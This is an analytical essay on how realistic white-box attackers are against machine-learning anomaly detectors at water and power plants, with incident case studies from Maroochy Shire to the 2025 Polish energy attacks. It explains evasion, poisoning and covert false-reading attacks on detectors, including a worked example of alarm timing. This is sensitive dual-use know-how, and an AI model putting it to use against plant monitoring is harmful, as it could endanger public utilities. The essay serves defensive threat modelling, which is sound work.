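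The logs are a second obstacle. The attack succeeded for 77 per cent of the target accesses and 100 per cent of the covering ones with the complete log, but for 70 and 25 per cent with partial knowledge. Eykholt and colleagues take partial knowledge to mean 30 per cent of a week's log, or 24,749 accesses. A physician who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know about 140 accesses. That estimate is probably low, since it counts one access per patient and nothing learned from colleagues, but the true number would have to be more than 100 times higher to reach 24,749.

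Xu and colleagues found that evasion transfers between different detection algorithms, so a nurse might be able to work out an evasion on a substitute model instead of the hospital's own. But building the substitute would require data, and a nurse sees very little of the log.

A shift operator at a waterworks can see much of what the detector receives on the control room screens, but the detector itself may be hard to reach. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) makes the same point about detectors that inspect network traffic, which run on machines that require high administrative privileges and communicate with only a few other devices. An attacker who controlled such a machine would also have more direct options than evasion.

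### Knowledge and position in one table

Separating the attacker's position from knowledge of the detector gives four combinations:

| | Knows the detector | Does not know the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | The waterworks engineer who retrains the detector every month | A shift operator who sees the alarms but has never seen the model |
| Outsider | A stranger who copied the model from a badly configured server | An intruder who has broken into a pumping station's network |

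Eykholt and colleagues describe a real case close to that of the stranger with the copied model. Researchers at the security firm SpiderSilk found source code and credentials belonging to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, on a misconfigured server. A malicious visitor could have used them to download information about the company's models.

Only the engineer who retrains the detector is both an insider and a white-box attacker, and even that engineer may not be able to change live sensor readings. Most plant employees probably have access closer to the shift operator's. The attacker in Ozbek and colleagues has another kind of access. This attacker can corrupt the training data but never touches the deployed detector, and could be an analyst who prepares files from the historian.

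People can also combine their access and knowledge. CISA's definition of insider threats includes collusion, often with criminals who recruit someone inside. A technician who can reach the sensor wiring and an outsider with a stolen copy of the neural network would together have nearly the capabilities that Jia and colleagues assume, although neither could carry out the attack alone.

### Hard cases

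Many people who work with a plant do not fit neatly into the table below. Its entries are typical, but a particular contract or account could give more or less access.

| Person | Insider? | Process knowledge | Detector knowledge | Live signals | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor replacing flow meters | yes | some | none | those meters | none directly |
| Former operator whose account still works | yes | good | little | whatever the account allows | perhaps, through the historian |
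| PLC vendor's engineer with remote access | yes | some | none | those passing through the PLCs | none directly |
| Developer who left before deployment | no | some | the design, but not the final weights | none | perhaps an old copy |
| Intruder with a stolen password | no | little at first | little at first | whatever the account allows | whatever the account allows |

An on-site contractor is the easiest to classify, because the operator has clearly granted them access. A contractor who installs flow meters can make a meter report a false value, but probably can't see the tank levels that the value has to match. This contractor resembles Erba and colleagues' fully constrained attacker, who is confined to one substation.

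The official definitions differ on the former operator. CISA's includes anyone who "had" access, while NIST's requires authorisation, and it is debatable whether an account left open by mistake counts as authorisation. If the test is whose access the attacker uses, the former operator remains an insider until the account is closed, and then becomes an outsider with the same knowledge of the process. They may not know that a detector exists if the plant installed it after they left. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that a September 2026 revision of the guide added guidance on access control and on employees who leave on bad terms.

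A vendor's engineer who logs in from another city is an insider because the operator has granted the access. The engineer may still fall outside NIST's definition for plants, which requires an insider to be "inside the security perimeter", depending on where the operator draws that perimeter. What the engineer can do depends on what the vendor sells. An engineer from the PLC vendor can reach live signals and may know the control program, but another company usually makes the detector. An engineer from the detector's vendor may have its weights, threshold and training data, but can't control the sensors through a connection that reaches only the detector.

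A developer who left before deployment knows the detector but has no access to the plant. CISA would call this person an insider because of that knowledge. In a threat model, calling them an outsider who knows the design is more informative, because they would still need a way into the plant.

A SCADA server cannot distinguish an intruder with a stolen password from an insider, because the login is valid. But the intruder lacks the password owner's experience, and can make up only some of the difference by reading manuals and old data, if the account allows it and nobody notices. Incident reports can blur the line between insiders and outsiders, because CISA's definition of an insider threat also covers harm that an insider causes unwittingly, for example by opening an infected attachment. A count of "insider incidents" may therefore include break-ins by outsiders whose only inside help was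 an employee's mistake.

### How fast a developer's knowledge goes out of date

A developer who leaves still knows one version of the detector. Kravchik and Shabtai describe periodic retraining on new plant data as common practice in industrial control. Retraining changes the weights and often the threshold, so the developer no longer has an exact copy of the detector on which to test false readings.

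Some of an attacker's knowledge stays accurate after the detector is retrained. The input signals and the type of model stay the same until someone changes them, and the way a tank responds to an open valve may not change for decades. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) treats an attacker as grey-box only if the attacker cannot reproduce what is missing, so a former developer who kept the training code and could obtain the new training data might come close to white-box knowledge. Without that data, the developer would be in roughly the same position as the grey-box attacker in *Baiting AI*. Erba and colleagues' black-box attacker knows nothing that retraining would make obsolete.

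The more retraining has changed the weights, the less useful the old ones are to an attacker. Suppose the developer of the tank detector leaves knowing that it predicts a rise in level of 2 centimetres a minute at the usual inflow and raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 5 centimetres for three minutes running. The operator then fits a new flow meter, which reads slightly higher than the old one. After retraining, the detector predicts a rise of only 1.9 centimetres a minute at the same reported inflow.

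A false level based on the old figure drifts from the expected level by 0.1 centimetres a minute. The residual passes 5 centimetres in minute 51, and the alarm sounds in minute 53. If the operator has also lowered the threshold to 3 centimetres, the alarm sounds in minute 33. In either case, the old knowledge would hide a half-hour attack but not an hour-long one. Someone who could read the live signals would notice the new rate after watching the tank fill a few times. The former developer can't do that without access to the plant.

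If nothing at the plant had changed, the retrained detector would still predict about 2 centimetres and the developer's figure would still be accurate. Neural networks are harder to judge because their weights can change a great deal between training runs while their predictions stay similar, so an attack based on the wrong weights may still succeed.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes a test of whether an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Attackers with all the knowledge they need calculate an evasion on one day, and the test compares how well it works against that day's detector and against versions retrained one and two days later. According to the paper's full title, evasion is especially impractical against "dynamic" detectors, which keep learning. But these detectors inspect network traffic, which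 changes whenever people install new software or use the network differently. The physics of a water tank is more stable, so knowledge of a plant's detector could last longer. Still, Shi and colleagues found on SWaT that a plant's readings can shift enough to make an old threshold useless.

What Kravchik and Shabtai's white-box attacker knows includes the detector's exact weights and its retraining schedule. A former developer might remember the schedule for years, but their knowledge of the weights would be out of date after the next retraining. To keep up, they would need a new copy of the detector after each retraining, or the code and all the data needed to imitate the retraining. To get either, they would need someone still inside, an account that still works or a way to break in.

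## The case for assuming that the attacker knows the detector

Few people know a detector completely, and retraining can make even their knowledge outdated. Researchers who assume an attacker with full knowledge have five main arguments, based on a principle from cryptography, the worst case, insiders and developers, state attackers, and the practice of other researchers. The first two would justify the assumption even if no such attacker ever attacked a plant, but the arguments about insiders and states depend on facts about real attackers.

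### Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Kloft and Laskov (2010) applied it to detectors in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. They argue that no defence should depend on keeping its workings secret, so researchers must assume the attacker knows which learning algorithm a detector uses and how it operates.

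That gives the attacker the design but not the learned parameters. Kloft and Laskov call obtaining the training data or the model "a more serious difficulty", but argue that an attacker can eavesdrop on the application that the detector protects, collect roughly the same normal data and learn roughly the same model. They then assume that the attacker knows the trained model precisely at every moment.

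The step from "roughly" to "precisely" is fairly safe for the detector they studied, which watches network traffic and is about as simple as a detector can be. It averages the training data and raises an alarm when a new data point x lies too far from the average c:

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n, with an alarm if ‖x − c‖ > r

Here r is the threshold. Suppose the level in a tank has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the operator and an eavesdropper each average 10,000 independent readings. Their averages will typically differ by about 10 × √(2/10,000), or 0.14 centimetres. Readings taken a second apart are nearly identical, so in practice the eavesdropper would have to listen for much longer. The eavesdropper still has to guess the threshold. If the detector is a neural network, the eavesdropper's weights would probably differ from the original's too.

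### What a detector has in place of a key

One objection is that a white-box test is unfair if a detector's weights serve as its key. Kerckhoffs's principle lets designers rely entirely on the secrecy of a cipher's key, a random value that users can replace without changing anything else if it leaks. Cryptographers don't test a cipher against an attacker who already has the key.

A detector's weights make a poor secret key. An operator can replace them by retraining, but the plant determines most of what the new network learns. The threshold is easier to change, but only a few values are usable, because a low one causes false alarms and a high one misses attacks. The training data are worse still, because they record the plant's physical behavior, which the operator cannot change after a leak.

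No part of a detector can therefore safely be assumed to stay secret, so Kloft and Laskov's assumption is reasonable. But it requires that the attacker can collect the data. At a plant, this could mean listening on the internal network for weeks, which is a lot to assume about the attacker's access.

In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach*, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2015) proposed a way to give a control system something closer to a real key. They assumed an attacker who knows the plant's equations and can read and change every signal between the plant and the control room. On an ordinary plant, this attacker could carry out a covert attack without making the alarm sound more often than in normal operation.

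The proposed defence adds quantities that respond to the process, and sensors to measure them. Weerakkody and Sinopoli suggest using the waste heat from a reaction, or electrical circuits with variable resistors. The way these quantities respond changes randomly over time, and only the defender knows how they currently respond. An attacker who falsifies the ordinary readings also has to falsify the extra ones to match. The controller ignores the extra sensors, so they do not affect how well it runs the process.

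A very simple version would fail. If one extra sensor reported the tank level multiplied by a secret factor that changed every minute, an attacker who read 24 while the level was 12 would immediately know that the factor was 2, and could send matching false values for the rest of the minute. Weerakkody and Sinopoli instead vary several quantities together, with noise in the readings, and change them quickly so that the attacker has too little data to work them out.

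The plant and the control room also have to agree on the changing values without sending them over a network that the attacker can read. Both can calculate them from a shared seed, the starting number for a pseudo-random number generator. The seed serves as a key, so the attacker may know the plant's equations and even the range of possible values, and the operator can choose a new seed when somebody who knew the old one leaves. But the operator has to buy and maintain the extra equipment, and still has to trust a few people with the seed. The scheme was also designed for a detector that calculates expected readings from equations, so using it with a neural network would take further work.

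### The worst case as a bound

Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, because the attacker can always ignore it. An attacker who knows everything about a detector can therefore do at least as much harm as one with the same access who knows less, so a detector that withstands the first will also withstand the second. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, likewise call an attacker with access to the model strictly stronger than one who can only eavesdrop.

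The logic is sound, but a test gives a bound only if it finds the best attack available to that attacker. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*, Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci (2024) chose a white-box attacker because white-box attacks succeed more often. They tried to disguise 407 attack records from BATADAL so that an autoencoder would accept them. Even when the attacker could alter all 51 inputs, 22.7 per cent of the attempts failed.

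An attacker with that much control could have succeeded every time by replacing each record with an old one that the detector had already accepted. So the failures reflect the search method, not the strength of the detector. Flatscher and colleagues note that the search sometimes stopped before it had reduced the error enough. When they trained the detector to resist disguised data, the average change that the attacker had to make rose from about 0.012 to 0.022 on their scale, but the share of failed attempts fell to 18.3 per cent.

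Zizzo and colleagues describe an earlier test with a similar problem. The attacker knew the detector fully and could foresee every state of the plant, but the researchers found no effective attack because the false data had to deceive the PLC and the detector at the same time. Kravchik and colleagues tried poisoning because evading a detector from a few sensors was difficult. The poisoning worked, so an operator would have been wrong to treat the failed evasion as the limit of what an attacker could do.

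Kloft and Laskov go further and argue that experiments cannot establish security, because security concerns what could happen, not what happens on average. They therefore work out the best possible poisoning attack on their averaging detector and how far it can shift the average. Suppose the attacker controls all the incoming data and has to move the average by five times the threshold distance r. If the detector starts with 1,000 data points and remembers everything it receives, its update rule implies that the attacker needs about 147,000 false points. If it gives the newest point a fixed weight of one in 1,000, so that old data gradually fade, 5,000 are enough. Kloft and Laskov also prove that when the attacker controls only a limited share of the data, there is an upper limit on the shift that no attack of this kind can exceed.

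A worst-case bound can be correct but still too loose to guide spending. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) considers an attacker who knows a plant with linear dynamics and can read and change all its inputs and outputs. This attacker can push the plant into any state its actuators can produce, while the reported readings keep exactly the same probability distribution as in normal operation. *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems* (2023) excludes a similar attacker from its analysis, on the grounds that such attackers could "potentially hide forever". No detector on the market does better than any other against them, so this worst case doesn't help a waterworks choose between two products.

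The usual solution is to assume that the attacker has full knowledge but limit something else. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) assumes an attacker who knows both the plant's physical behaviour and its detector, and checks whether this attacker can bring the plant into an unsafe state before the alarm sounds. If a waterworks learns that falsifying one level sensor is enough to overflow a tank unnoticed, and falsifying another is not, the operator knows which sensor to protect first.

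### People who know the detector

Anyone who built or maintains the detector, such as a disgruntled insider or an outside developer, could turn against the operator. An attacker with full knowledge is therefore possible, and a careful test should include one.

It is hard to find a paper that explicitly argues that an insider may know a learned detector. Weerakkody and Sinopoli come close, writing that a malicious insider might know the system model. Their example is the attacker in the Maroochy Shire sewage incident, whom they describe as a disgruntled employee. But the system model consists of the plant's equations, and their paper does not involve a learned detector. Papernot and colleagues mention an internal adversary who may have access to a learned model, but only as a brief illustration about network traffic. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*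 (2025) warns that disconnecting a plant from outside networks cannot guarantee protection against insiders. That warning is about access and does not depend on whether the insider knows about the detector.

*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) studies attacks on a model that locates faults on a power grid. The attacker is more like an outside developer, who can reach the training data or the supply chain and may take part in the training. The paper still assumes that the attacker has only partial knowledge of the model's architecture or the system.

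The main objection is that the people who know the detector may not be likely attackers. Hassanzadeh (2019) reviewed 15 incidents in the water sector and found that insider threats recur, but an insider need not know anything about a detector. Suppose that 200 employees and contractors have some access to a plant, and three of them know the detector's weights. If all 200 are equally likely to turn hostile, only 1.5 per cent of insider attackers will know the weights.

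Some plants may even have no employees with white-box knowledge of the detector. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a 2021 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, points out that an organisation that buys its detector may see only the alerts. The vendor trains the model, and the customer cannot inspect its parameters. A disgruntled engineer at such a plant has no access to the weights, so only the vendor's staff could be white-box attackers.

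Attackers, however, are not a random sample of the staff. Someone who knows how to defeat the detector may be more tempted to try, and an outsider planning an attack could seek out one of the three people who know it. The harm could also be great enough to make a 1.5 per cent share worth worrying about. These points seem right, but they only justify testing this attacker alongside more common ones. Because the operator knows who the three people are, it can also use remedies that cost less than a more robust detector, such as recording every time one of them opens the model file and retraining the detector when one of them leaves.

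### State attackers

Kravchik and colleagues give a different reason in their 2021 paper on poisoning. They write that "assuming the most knowledgeable adversary is not unrealistic" because state-sponsored groups commonly attack industrial control systems. This assumes, without saying so, that a state can find out whatever it needs. In the 2022 extension, they are more cautious and refer only to an attacker who has knowledge about the model.

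Both papers also give a more modest reason for the assumption, that they were the first to demonstrate such poisoning. Showing that an attack is possible requires only one attacker who can carry it out, and it makes sense to begin with the strongest. This is a good reason for a first experiment but a weaker one for each experiment that follows.

A state attacker may know a process in depth without knowing the detector's weights, which weakens the argument from state attackers. A state's engineers could learn how a treatment plant operates from manuals, control programs and people who have worked there, but the weights may be in a single file on one server. *INVARLLM* (2024), a detection method that uses a language model to help extract physical rules, assumes attackers with partial or full knowledge of the plant's physical and control models. Its threat model does not mention knowledge of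 the detector.

In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) argue that it takes significant resources to acquire what a white-box attacker needs, such as an exact plant model, noise levels and detector thresholds. They cite a security standard for road vehicles that rates the feasibility of an attack by the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the system and window of opportunity. The white-box assumption, they say, implicitly gives the attacker high scores on all three. A state certainly has the expertise, but it may have to work for years to gain the knowledge and opportunity at a particular plant, and it could fail.

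### How much an outsider can learn from data

Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants*, studied what an outsider could do with a good model of a plant. They simulated fluoride dosing at a treatment works in Malaysia, using a model that other researchers had derived from readings taken every 15 minutes. In this model, raising the dosing signal by one unit has no effect for the first 27 minutes, then eventually raises the fluoride concentration by 0.93 units. The attacker sits between the controller and the plant, changes the dose, and subtracts the predicted effect from the reported concentration.

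The more accurate the prediction, the better this hides the change. An attacker who expected a rise of 0.80 units instead of 0.93 would leave 0.13 units visible in the readings until the plant's controller reacted to them. One who assumed a delay of 12 minutes would start subtracting a quarter of an hour too early, and the reported concentration would fall for no apparent reason.

Mattos and colleagues compared two ways of detecting such attacks. One keeps a running total of deviations, and the other, PASAD, learns a signal's normal pattern from its past values. PASAD was better at detecting gradual changes, particularly when the attacker had an accurate model of the plant. So even for an attacker who understands the plant very well, the difficulty of avoiding detection can depend on which detector the operator has installed.

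Mattos and colleagues assume that the attacker has already learned how the plant responds. To find out whether real attackers do this, they searched public accounts of 30 incidents at water facilities over 11 years. They found only indirect signs, such as intruders who stayed in a network for a long time before acting, or who changed control settings. They think it more likely that investigators cannot detect this kind of learning than that attackers rarely attempt it. The evidence fits either explanation, because an intruder who stays in a network for a long time could instead be stealing data.

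Learning from ordinary records may also be difficult. The controller is meant to keep the fluoride concentration near its target, so the records may contain few large changes. An attacker can make changes deliberately and observe the response, but this risks alerting the operators before the real attack begins.

A state attacker may not need the detector's weights. Ud din and colleagues trained their attack using only recordings of normal driving. In a simulation, it made an electric car leave its lane by 2.51 metres while evading five detectors. In real-time tests with truck hardware, it caused a speed error of about 8 kilometres an hour and stayed below the detection threshold. The attacker needed long, high-quality recordings, and the conditions during the attack had to match them. These figures shouldn't be applied to a waterworks, but they show that evading a detector doesn't always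 require inside knowledge of it.

In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also expects machine learning to help advanced attackers model an industrial process and so reduce the number of attacks that fail. Together, these results are a good reason to test detectors against very capable attackers, for whom a white-box attacker is a convenient substitute, but they are a much weaker reason to believe that states know a detector's weights.

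### What other papers assume

Kravchik and colleagues add that related research uses the same threat model, and cite three papers. Jia and colleagues call full knowledge of the detector a standard assumption in attacks on neural networks. Both groups imply that a field would not settle on an assumption without good reason, so a new paper can safely adopt it.

Jia and colleagues support the assumption by citing earlier research on neural networks in general, where researchers usually attack a model that they have trained or downloaded themselves. Such researchers already have full knowledge of the model, so their work is very weak evidence of what an intruder at a power station would know. It would be better evidence if they had investigated what attackers at real plants know. And if five papers take the assumption from a sixth, all six rest on one judgement, so citing more of them adds no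 support.

The best argument for the convention of assuming a white-box attacker is that it lets researchers compare detectors. If every researcher assumed a different attacker, nobody could tell whether a detector did better because it was stronger or because its test was easier. This benefit is smaller than it looks, because "white-box" means different things in different papers.

Not everyone follows the convention, either. The grey-box attacker in *Baiting AI*, for example, does not know the detectors' weights or thresholds. Flatscher and colleagues used a white-box attacker, but they describe black-box attacks as more realistic and call for further research on them.

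### What an intruder could reach

Apruzzese and colleagues considered an intruder who has already taken over one or more computers in an organisation's network, and asked what the intruder could find out about the detector. They studied detectors that inspect network traffic, but much of the reasoning applies to industrial plants.

| What would help the attacker | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
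| The training data | They are on a well-protected machine, or with the vendor |
| The features | An expert can guess some of them, but rarely all |
| The trained model | It is on a machine that needs high administrative privileges |
| Feedback from the detector | Alerts go only to the security staff |
| The ability to change the features directly | The attacker would have to control part of the detector |

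The most realistic attacker, in their view, knows some of the features, gets no feedback, has no access to the training data and can change only the traffic itself. The least realistic fully controls the training data or the model of a commercial detector, which would probably require breaking into the vendor. They also worry that defenders may spend money on unrealistic threats, or conclude from the many published attacks that machine-learning detectors are useless.

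A skilled and determined attacker could buy the commercial detector that the target uses and experiment with it in private. The attacker would need to know which product that is, pay for it and build a network resembling the target's, and might still not discover the model's internal settings. If the target is a plant, the attacker would presumably also need the plant's own data, because a detector trained on another waterworks would expect different readings.

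Apruzzese and colleagues disagree less than they seem to with Kloft and Laskov, who think that an eavesdropper can obtain a learned model fairly easily. Apruzzese and colleagues mean the actual training files and model, while Kloft and Laskov mean similar data and a similar model. The practical question is whether an attack developed on the similar model also succeeds against the real one. It very probably does if the detector only calculates an average, but somebody has to test it if the detector is a neural network.

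In some ways a plant is easier to attack than an office network. The attacker can more easily guess which features the detector uses, because a detector at a waterworks almost certainly uses levels, flows and pump states.

### Reading a model and controlling it

Apruzzese and colleagues also claim that an attacker who controls the detector has better options than evasion, which would leave little reason to study white-box evasion. For example, an intruder who can raise the tank detector's threshold from 5 centimetres to 50 metres does not need to calculate a false level that stays within 5 centimetres.

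This argument is convincing about an attacker who controls the detector, but a white-box attacker only has to read the model, which doesn't require control. A copy could be in a backup, on an engineer's laptop or on the vendor's server. Somebody who steals it can test false readings at home for months, but cannot change the threshold or switch off the alarm at the plant. Apruzzese and colleagues mention that the readable source code of a detector built in-house may be on a different machine from the detector. They count this as an obstacle because an intruder who reaches the detector may not find the code, but it also means that an intruder might find the code without reaching the detector.

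A login to the live system can be limited in the same way. An analyst with a read-only account might be able to open the model and see the alarms but not change either, so evasion would be useful to this person too.

An attacker with full control still has a reason to send false readings. Switching off the detector leaves the true level on the operators' screens, and they may notice that the tank is about to overflow or that the detector is off. False readings sent between the PLC and SCADA can deceive both the operators and the detector. An attacker who controlled the detector would still want the readings to look plausible to a person, but the readings would no longer have to satisfy the detector's threshold.

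The second claim therefore applies only to attackers who learn the weights by taking over the live detector. It does not apply to those who have a stolen copy of the model, or who can read the model but not change it. The first claim, that the weights are hard to obtain, applies to all of these attackers.

Surveys of practitioners ought to help establish how hard the weights are to get. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a survey by Kumar and colleagues which, by their account, found that businesses know about attacks on machine learning but do not treat them as a top priority, because no defence works well in practice. Apruzzese and colleagues take this as evidence that most published attacks are infeasible. That doesn't follow, since a company may neglect a feasible attack if it has no way to stop it.

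Businesses' priorities don't show what an intruder could reach. A waterworks operator can learn more about its own plant by listing every place that holds a copy of the model, including backups and the vendor's systems, and everyone who can open a copy.

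## Who has attacked plants, and what they knew

According to court files and incident reports, insiders, outside developers and states have all interfered with industrial processes. It is much harder to find an attacker in these records who knew anything about a detector.

### The site supervisor at Maroochy Shire

The standard example of a knowledgeable insider is Vitek Boden, who attacked the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, in 2000. He never worked for the council that ran the system, although Weerakkody and Sinopoli call him a disgruntled employee. Drawing on the court record, Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that he spent about two years as site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed radio-controlled equipment at the council's pumping stations. He resigned in December 1999, asked the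 council for a job, and learned in January 2000 that it would not hire him.

Faults began soon afterwards. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the council suspected the new system and brought Hunter Watertech back to reinstall and check it. The faults continued, and the engineers could see little of what was happening because the system did not log its radio traffic. They added a logging program in February and by mid-March had concluded that a person was responsible.

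Mr Yager, who worked for the contractor, noticed that the false messages were identified as coming from pumping station 14, which was working properly. He renumbered the real station, so any later message from "14" had to be false. The attacker then switched to another number. On 23 April the attacker used station 4's identity to disable the alarms at four stations, and police stopped Boden's car that night. They found a two-way radio, a laptop and a pumping station computer that belonged to Hunter Watertech and was set to identify itself as station 4.

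About 800,000 litres of raw sewage had run into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Idaho National Laboratory puts the cost at 176,000 Australian dollars for the council and more than 500,000 for Hunter Watertech. Boden received a two-year sentence. In May 2002 the appeal court set aside six of his 30 convictions but did not change the sentence, according to Queensland Judgments, which publishes the state's court decisions. Abrams and Weiss, however, write that he lost his appeal.

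Abrams and Weiss call Boden the "ultimate insider" because of what he knew. Witnesses testified that whoever sent the messages knew the system in more detail than even the council's technical staff were likely to. But Boden had no usable access from the council when he attacked. He got in with equipment taken from his former employer, which makes him an outsider at that point and a good example of an outside developer.

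He is a poor example of a white-box attacker. He knew the radio system, the configuration software and the pumping stations, but Abrams and Weiss found that the council had no cyber defences at all, so there was no detector for him to know about. He hid his actions by impersonating real stations and silencing alarms, but neither required him to calculate a reading that a model would classify as normal.

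### Access that outlasted the job

Two American cases are closer to the ordinary idea of an insider. The Post Rock water district in Kansas, which served about 1,500 retail customers, hired Wyatt Travnichek in January 2018. His duties included monitoring the plant after hours through a remote login. He resigned a year later. On 27 March 2019 somebody used the remote login to shut down the plant and turn off one of its filters, and investigators traced the intrusion to Travnichek's phone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas, in *Kansas Man Pleads Guilty to Water Facility Tampering* (2021). The login relied on a shared pass code, according to an Associated Press story carried by News Radio KMAN (2021). Travnichek pleaded guilty, and both sides recommended a prison sentence of a year and a day.

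From 2016 until he resigned at the end of 2020, Rambler Gallo was the instrumentation and control technician for the contractor that ran the water plant at Discovery Bay, California, which served 15,000 residents. While he still had the job, he installed software that let him reach the plant's network from his own computer. In January 2021 he used it to uninstall the plant's main operating and monitoring software. The indictment, as summarised in *Tracy Resident Charged With Computer Attack On Discovery Bay Water Treatment Facility* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2023), also accuses him of turning off the servers. St. Clair (2024) reports that he received six months of home confinement and three years of probation, and had to pay $44,250 in restitution.

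Both men knew their plants from working there, and Gallo, who maintained the instruments, probably knew Discovery Bay very well. Prosecutors in both cases mentioned neither a detector that uses process data nor any attempt to falsify readings. A shutdown is obvious to anyone who looks at the control screen, and whoever caused the one at Post Rock seems not to have tried to disguise it. Gallo removed the monitoring software, which fits the argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that an attacker who controls the defences has simpler options than evasion.

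The word "disgruntled" also may not fit all three men. Boden had fallen out with one organisation and been turned down by another. Travnichek told investigators that he was drunk and remembered nothing. In their public statements about Gallo, prosecutors described how much disruption he intended but not his motive.

All three men had already left their jobs. Changing a pass code or removing unknown remote-access software might have stopped two of them, at far less cost than a detector that can withstand a white-box attacker. These cases are weak evidence about current employees, whose access the operator can't simply switch off.

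### Stuxnet and the engineering of damage

Stuxnet is the clearest case of outsiders who knew a process in detail. This malware, which security companies discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. It interfered only when it found the arrangement of controllers and equipment used at Natanz, and it drove the centrifuges outside the conditions they could tolerate. Meanwhile, it played back earlier, normal readings, so the operators' screens showed nothing unusual.

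Stuxnet combined physical damage with falsified readings, as many white-box attackers in the research literature do. But it hid the damage by replaying earlier readings, which needs no advance knowledge if the replay covers every sensor. Its developers needed their expertise mainly to work out how to damage centrifuges. Nothing in the public record suggests that Natanz had a learned detector, so the case can't show whether the attackers could have obtained its weights.

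An even older piece of malware required similar expertise. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes fast16, which the research group SentinelLabs uncovered and whose core parts date from 2005. It corrupts the results of engineering simulations without touching machinery, and the engineers would have seen no sign that their answers were wrong. Some of its triggers respond only to calculations relevant to nuclear weapons, so whoever wrote it must have understood weapon design.

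Such expertise is rare. The security company Kaspersky reviewed roughly 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and Help Net Security reports that most involved phishing, backdoors in ordinary computers, or ransomware. In one of the few that damaged equipment, an intruder at an Israeli food producer changed valve settings in a refrigeration system. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Profero, which handled the response, attributes the campaign to a group directed by the Iranian state.

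The article infers from the damage that the attacker understood refrigeration. That seems likely, but the damage alone doesn't prove it, because an intruder who forces valves open without understanding them could also find a destructive combination by chance.

ZionSiphon is malware meant to attack Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, but it can't do so. The security company Darktrace found that an error in its targeting check makes it delete itself before it does anything. The function that was supposed to raise chlorine levels only adds text to a file. The part that spreads the malware on USB drives works, so its author had finished the ordinary computing but not the industrial part.

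### Oldsmar, which may not have been an attack

In February 2021 the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office announced an unlawful intrusion at a water plant in Florida (*Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant*, 2021). An employee had watched the setting for sodium hydroxide, which controls acidity, rise from 100 parts per million to about 11,000, and immediately put it back. Officials said other safeguards would have prevented any harm. For two years, members of Congress and federal agencies cited the case as a warning.

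Later statements undermined that account. The FBI told CyberScoop that it had been unable to confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the incident (*Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*). Al Braithwaite, the former city manager, called it a "non-event" and said the employee praised for catching the change had probably made it by accident. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, had suggested early on that somebody might have meant to type 110 or 111 and failed to delete the zeros that followed.

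Oldsmar can no longer be used as evidence of what attackers know, because there may have been no attacker. The FBI's statement doesn't rule out an intruder, and the sheriff's office told CyberScoop in 2023 that its case was still open. Contractor's *Wave of Cyberattacks Targets Nation's Water Infrastructure*, published in 2026, still lists the incident as an attack by an unauthorised user.

### Outsiders with ordinary passwords

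In April 2025 hackers opened a gate at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and released about 500 litres of water a second for four hours. The dam mainly supplies a fish farm. The head of Norway's security police blamed Russian hackers, and the Russian embassy called the accusation unfounded, as Adomaitis and Fouché (2025) report in *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April*. The suspected way in was a weak password on a web control panel, according to a summary by the security training organisation SANS.

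The release was about 7.2 million litres, nine times the volume of the Maroochy spill. But it was river water, and WaterISAC's *Threat Actors' Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025) notes that the riverbed could have carried up to 20,000 litres a second. Nobody was hurt. The attack required hardly any process knowledge, because an intruder who knows nothing about dams can understand a control that opens a gate. The intruder would have needed more knowledge to choose a dam and a time at which the extra water would cause a flood.

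The Polish attacks of 29 December 2025 were much larger, hitting at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national incident response team, describes how the attackers damaged control equipment at the farms, much of which still had its default passwords. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, the attackers had spent months inside the network and stolen information about its operations. Security software on the plant's computers blocked the malware they sent to erase data.

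The attackers disrupted a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies 50,000 residents. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened, and published its account in August 2026 in *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The attackers came in from a compromised wind farm, through a private mobile data network that the grid operator managed, and reached a controller at the plant that still had its default password. They explored the plant's network for a week and then stopped several PLCs. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Staff restored the controllers from backups, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

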